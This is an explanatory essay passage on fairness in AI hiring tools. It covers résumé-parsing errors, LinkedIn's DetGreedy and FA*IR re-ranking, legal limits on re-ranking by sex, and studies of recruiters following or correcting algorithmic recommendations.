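Skills can also reproduce the division between men's and women's jobs. Adhikari, Vethman and colleagues (2023), in *Gender mobility in the labor market with skills-based matching models*, drew five work activities at random from each O\*NET occupation and used nine matching methods to find the ten occupations with the most similar activities. They then correlated the share of women in each occupation with the average share in its ten matches. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.72. If people followed such recommendations, many would move to jobs with a similar mix of men and women. The most accurate methods tended to have the highest correlations, but two equally accurate methods had correlations of 0.60 and 0.67, so it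 is sometimes possible to choose a method with a lower correlation without losing accuracy.

The researchers did not test matching by title, so these results don't show that skills are worse than titles. The correlation also doesn't measure how much the share of women would differ between people's current occupations and the recommended ones. If every occupation's matches averaged exactly halfway between its own share of women and 50%, the correlation would be 1, yet a woman in an occupation that is 90% female would get recommendations averaging 70%. Some similarity is also legitimate, since nurses and dental assistants share skills.

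Uneven extraction is a bigger worry for an individual employer. The software has to find several skills but only one current title, so it has more chances to miss something. Women in Murciano-Goroff's study were also less likely than men to list programming languages they had used, and software can't extract a skill that isn't in the text. Adhikari and colleagues cite research that attributes part of the low pay in female-dominated occupations to the low visibility of skills associated with women. If employers and taxonomies leave out these skills, switching from titles to skills could leave the people who have them with less evidence of their qualifications.

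How the employer filters on skills may affect fairness as much as how well the software finds them. In the earlier example, the filter with an impact ratio of 0.58 requires all three skills. If it required any two of the three, 97% of group A's qualified applicants and 84% of group B's would pass, and the ratio would rise to 0.87. The looser rule would also admit some people who really lack one of the skills, so a recruiter would have to check for the third skill in an interview or a short test.

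## Can a ranked list be made fairer after scoring?

Re-ranking changes the order of the list without changing candidates' scores, for example to give women a larger share of the places near the top. The best-documented use in hiring is at LinkedIn, whose search tool helps recruiters find people to contact.

### How LinkedIn's method fills each place

Geyik and colleagues start with a target share p for each group. At every depth k, the number of people from a group must lie between p × k rounded down and p × k rounded up:

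⌊p × k⌋ ≤ number from the group in the top k ≤ ⌈p × k⌉

With a target of 40% for women, the top five must include exactly two women, and the top six must include two or three. The algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from first place downwards:

1. If a group would fall below its minimum at this place, the algorithm picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from that group.
2. If no group would, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

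Suppose six men and four women apply for the job Dana Keller wants, and the target for women is 40%, their share of the applicants. The software missed two of Keller's skills, so she scores 0.75 instead of 0.87.

| Candidate | Score | Place by score | Place after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Man 2 | 0.90 | 2 | 2 |
| Man 3 | 0.88 | 3 | 4 |
| Man 4 | 0.86 | 4 | 6 |
| Man 5 | 0.84 | 5 | 7 |
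| Woman 1 | 0.83 | 6 | 3 |
| Man 6 | 0.81 | 7 | 9 |
| Woman 2 | 0.79 | 8 | 5 |
| Woman 3 | 0.77 | 9 | 8 |
| Keller | 0.75 | 10 | 10 |

Men take the first two places because the minimum for women is still zero. The minimum rises to one at third place, so Woman 1 moves up. Either sex could take fourth place, and Man 3 gets it because he has the higher score. Woman 2 takes fifth. A recruiter who opens only the first five résumés will see Women 1 and 2 instead of Men 4 and 5, and the average score of the five falls from 0.880 to 0.864.

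With four or more groups, such as combinations of sex and age, DetGreedy may be unable to meet every minimum. Geyik and colleagues also designed a method that always meets them all. It adds a group's next candidate each time that group's minimum rises, then moves higher-scoring candidates up as far as the minimums allow.

### Why a misread candidate stays at the bottom

DetGreedy never changes the order within a group, so Keller is still last. If the software had read her résumé correctly, re-ranking would have put her third, Woman 1 fifth, and Woman 2 outside the top five. The top five includes two women either way, so an audit of group shares would not detect that Woman 2 has the place Keller should have had.

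Reading the résumé correctly would also have prevented the drop in average score in this example. With Keller in third place, the re-ranked top five average 0.880, the same as the five men who led the original list.

Reading errors can also lower a group's target. LinkedIn calculated the target from the people who matched the recruiter's search, and someone whose skills the software missed may not match. In the earlier example with three required skills, the software recognised 146 of the 200 qualified people in group A but only 84 of the 200 in group B. Group B's target would then be 84/230, or 36.5%, and the top 25 would need only nine people from group B, instead of the 12 it would need if the software had found everyone's skills. The list could meet this target even though the software had missed more than half of group B's qualified people.

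### LinkedIn's test and what it does now

LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half got lists re-ranked by DetGreedy, and the rest got lists ordered by score.

| | Order of score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum for each sex | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-off sex in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

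A skew of −0.259 means the worse-off sex had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted changed by no more than about 1%, which was not statistically significant. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all its recruiters.

The test is good evidence that re-ranking need not make a search tool less useful. It is weaker evidence about fairness to candidates, because the published results include the total number of messages but not how many went to women or who got a job.

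It is unclear whether LinkedIn still re-ranks candidates. MIT Technology Review (2021) described the system as still ensuring a representative mix of men and women. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) sets out a later framework that treats re-ranking as an optional product decision. The paper also describes "diversity nudges", messages that tell a recruiter when a search returns few women and suggest broader criteria.

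The best outside evidence comes from *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers collected rankings of about 26,000 people from 78 searches and never saw a diversity nudge. They inferred each person's sex, mostly from first names. In the searches where they could retrieve nearly the whole list, women were under-represented in the first 25 results almost every time, but the gap had nearly disappeared by about 75th place.

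Women's skew in these lists went as low as about −1.5, or 22% of their expected share. The 2018 limits would not allow this, because if a list follows them and includes at least one woman so far, women must have more than half their target share, a skew above −0.69. The low values may partly reflect wrong guesses about sex, or how the audit treated depths with no women, where the logarithm is undefined. The researchers also used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product. Still, the results suggest LinkedIn was not applying the published limits to these searches.

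The near-equality further down the list is weak evidence of fairness, because the share of women in any list must approach their share of the pool near the end, and several lists had fewer than 200 people. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) found the same pattern on a résumé search engine, where rankings were more likely to count as fair when users saw more results. A recruiter who stops after the first page sees the most unequal part of the list.

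### Which share should be the target?

Suppose women make up 50% of the local workforce, 40% of the applicants and 30% of the applicants the software rates as qualified. The top ten would need to include five, four or three women, depending on which share the employer chose as its target.

Geyik and colleagues chose to match the qualified pool, meaning everyone who met the recruiter's search criteria. A recruiter who learns that 30% of the matching sales associates in a city are women will find about the same share at the top of the list. Matching all of LinkedIn's members instead would require the same mix of men and women in every search, whether for nurses or electricians.

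But the qualified pool can be distorted by errors in the criteria or in the software that applies them. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues point out that a job's stated requirements may be too narrow and exclude women who could do it equally well. Using the applicant pool instead avoids both overly narrow requirements and the parser's errors, but it ignores real differences in qualifications. A workforce target could also offset barriers that stopped women from applying, but if few qualified women apply, the software would have to move people who cannot do the job up the list.

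An employer could improve the qualified-pool target by having people read a random sample of all the applications, including those the software rejected. If women made up 38% of the applicants these readers judged qualified, but only 30% of those the software judged qualified, the employer could use 38% as the target. The gap would also be a reason to check the parser.

### Testing for chance and sharing attention

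FA\*IR, which Zehlike and colleagues published in 2017, changes a list only when chance is an unlikely explanation for the shortage of a group. For the first k places, at each value of k, it calculates how likely such a shortage would be if every place had the same fixed chance of going to a member of that group. If each place has a 40% chance of going to a woman, the probability of no women is 0.6⁴, or 13%, in the top four and 7.8% in the top five. With a threshold of 10%, the top four may all be men but the top five must include a woman.

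In Keller's list, FA\*IR would swap Woman 1 with Man 5 and leave everyone else in place. The average score of the top five would fall by only 0.002. But testing ten depths at this threshold would reject about 11% of the lists that the coin produced, so the full method uses a stricter threshold. Under that threshold, the original order would pass even though it has no women in the top five.

This restraint makes sense if a single list is unbalanced by chance. It works less well if women are slightly underrepresented across thousands of searches, because each list can pass the test even when the overall pattern is very unlikely to be chance. LinkedIn's limits catch such shortfalls, but they also move candidates in lists where nothing was wrong. Geyik and colleagues preferred the limits partly because they are easier to explain than a significance test.

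Other methods divide exposure among candidates over many searches. Man 5 scores only 0.01 points higher than Woman 1, but he gets more exposure every time the list is ordered by score. If the software ranked each of them ahead of the other in half of the searches, their exposure would be equal. Behzad and colleagues describe Singh and Joachims's framework as similarly giving each group exposure in proportion to its relevance over many rankings.

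When a vacancy has only one ranked list, there may be no later search in which the person ranked second can be placed first. Changing the order also creates a problem for recruiters, who may not find the same people when they return the next day. Behzad and colleagues repeated searches over several days and found that men's and women's positions were not equally stable.

Re-ranking can also follow a correction to the training data. Arafan and colleagues combined the two in 2022 to reduce gender differences in candidate recommendations, according to Kumar, Grosz and colleagues' review, *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain*. Combining them makes sense because better training data can change the order among women, which re-ranking does not. But Arafan and colleagues measured fairness by NDKL, which compares only the groups' shares at each depth. NDKL would be the same whether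 Keller or Woman 2 was in the top five, so it cannot show whether the right women moved up.

### May an employer use sex or race to change the order?

Man 4 scored 0.86 and lost his place in the top five to a woman who scored 0.79. Critics of group-based re-ranking would say he lost it because of his sex. Supporters would reply that this assumes the scores measure ability fairly, when the software may have underrated the women.

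LinkedIn's scores give some support to the second view. According to Behzad and colleagues, they combine estimates of whether someone is qualified and whether the person will reply. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better candidate. MIT Technology Review also reported that men list more skills in which they are less proficient and approach recruiters more aggressively. But neither point shows that any particular man's score was too high.

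In the United States, an employer can be liable for disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act if it uses a biased ranking without correcting it. But since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of "employment related tests" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Re-ranking candidates by sex closely resembles these practices, though it is unclear whether a match score from a résumé counts as such a test.

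In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a county agency to consider sex as one factor in a promotion, under a voluntary plan for jobs in which few women worked. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer that re-ranks every list without first investigating the scores would therefore be in a weak legal position. Correcting how the parser reads titles is much safer, because it does not treat anyone differently by sex or race.

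EU law allows some positive action for women, but the Court of Justice has limited it. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected automatic priority for women who were as well qualified as the men, and in *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. But in *Badeck* (2000) it accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented. A re-ranked list is arguably closer to the interview rule, because it affects whose résumé a recruiter reads rather than who gets the job. A list that decides who is rejected would be harder to defend. Re-ranking by ethnicity would also have to meet the strict conditions for using specially protected data.

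Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues propose a compromise that treats accurate scoring and equal shares of the list as separate questions. By default, LinkedIn tests its recruiter search for predictive parity, meaning that people with the same score should succeed at the same rate whatever their group. If 30% of women who score 0.80 succeed but only 20% of men with that score do, the model scores women too low relative to men. LinkedIn first looks for a fix that doesn't use anyone's sex, such as better training data, and adjusts scores by sex only as a last resort. It treats any further effort to raise a group's share of the list as a separate product decision.

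They would use uncertain data on group membership to measure bias but not to correct it. An average can be adjusted for a known rate of wrong labels, but a correction based on a wrong label wrongly changes a particular person's score. This is a strong objection to re-ranking by inferred race. Behzad and colleagues report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity.

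Predictive parity would not help Keller either, because raising every woman's score by the same amount leaves her behind the other women. Another idea in the same framework might help her more. In about 5% of sessions, the software would show people who may be qualified but about whom it has too little data. If a recruiter contacted Keller and she did well, the model could learn from the result. But the software could show her only if the search had retrieved her.

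### Do recruiters correct a biased ranking or follow it?

A re-ranked list changes little if recruiters choose the same people as before. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied what recruiters did with 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site. For each vacancy, the software recommended 100 people. Recruiters could check this list and then search the database, or skip the list and only search. They usually contacted 15 to 25 people.

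The table shows the women's rate of selection from the whole database divided by the men's. In the first row, the selected candidates are the software's top recommendations, limited to the number of candidates the recruiter went on to contact.

| People counted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, where recruiters checked the list | 0.71 |
| People contacted from that list | 0.79 |
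| People contacted from the searches that followed | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted, list checked | 0.85 |
| Everyone contacted, list skipped | 0.81 |

Recruiters partly corrected the software's list and chose a more balanced group when they searched for themselves. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together did better than either alone. This is less certain, because recruiters decided which lists to check, often according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The gap between 0.85 and 0.81 could reflect those differences. (The paper's text gives the difference as 0.063, but its averages give 0.041.)

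A ratio below 1 also doesn't prove bias, because it compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, whatever the job. Some of the gap may come from there being more vacancies in male-dominated fields. But when the researchers compared men and women within 87 job categories, they found that recruiters contacted men at a higher rate in 85% of them, so differences between fields can't easily explain the whole gap.

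Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and sex from its recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have guessed some candidates' sex and tried to choose a balanced group. Or they may have recognised qualified women whom the software had underrated. That would matter for Keller, because a person who reads her résumé can notice the work the software missed. More balanced choices did not seem to make the recruiters less successful, since the share of candidates who responded positively was, if anything, very slightly higher.

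In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people were much less independent of AI recommendations. The researchers showed 528 people in the United States a job description and five men's résumés, and asked them to choose three men to interview. Two White and two non-White candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was unsuitable. Without AI recommendations, participants chose more White than non-White candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. That share rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-White ones. People who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to some extent.

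The experiment's design probably encouraged this. Participants had to choose three of four equally good candidates in four minutes, so they always had to favour one group, and following the AI was an easy way to break the tie. They were also online volunteers who saw recommendations, not recruiters working down a ranked list. Jobindex's recruiters could reject a recommendation because someone else was better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about close decisions than about cases where the AI recommends someone clearly worse.

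Participants who took a test of unconscious associations before choosing candidates were up to 13 percentage points more likely to go against racial stereotypes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in training. That seems premature, because none of the individual comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant.

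Balanced lists don't guarantee balanced choices either. Kaya and Bogers describe a 2019 study by Peng and colleagues in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. Balancing the lists reduced gender bias in some occupations, but the bias persisted in others where people had strong preferences. They also cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggesting that recruiters can become less attentive when the AI is better. With a more accurate ranking, recruiters might therefore be less likely to notice the candidates the software still misreads.

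Keller's best chance at a company like Jobindex would be a recruiter who searches beyond the recommended list. Jobindex's recruiters can search by job title and category, but software assigns the categories to résumés. If the software had filed her under logistics, a search limited to accounting would miss her too.
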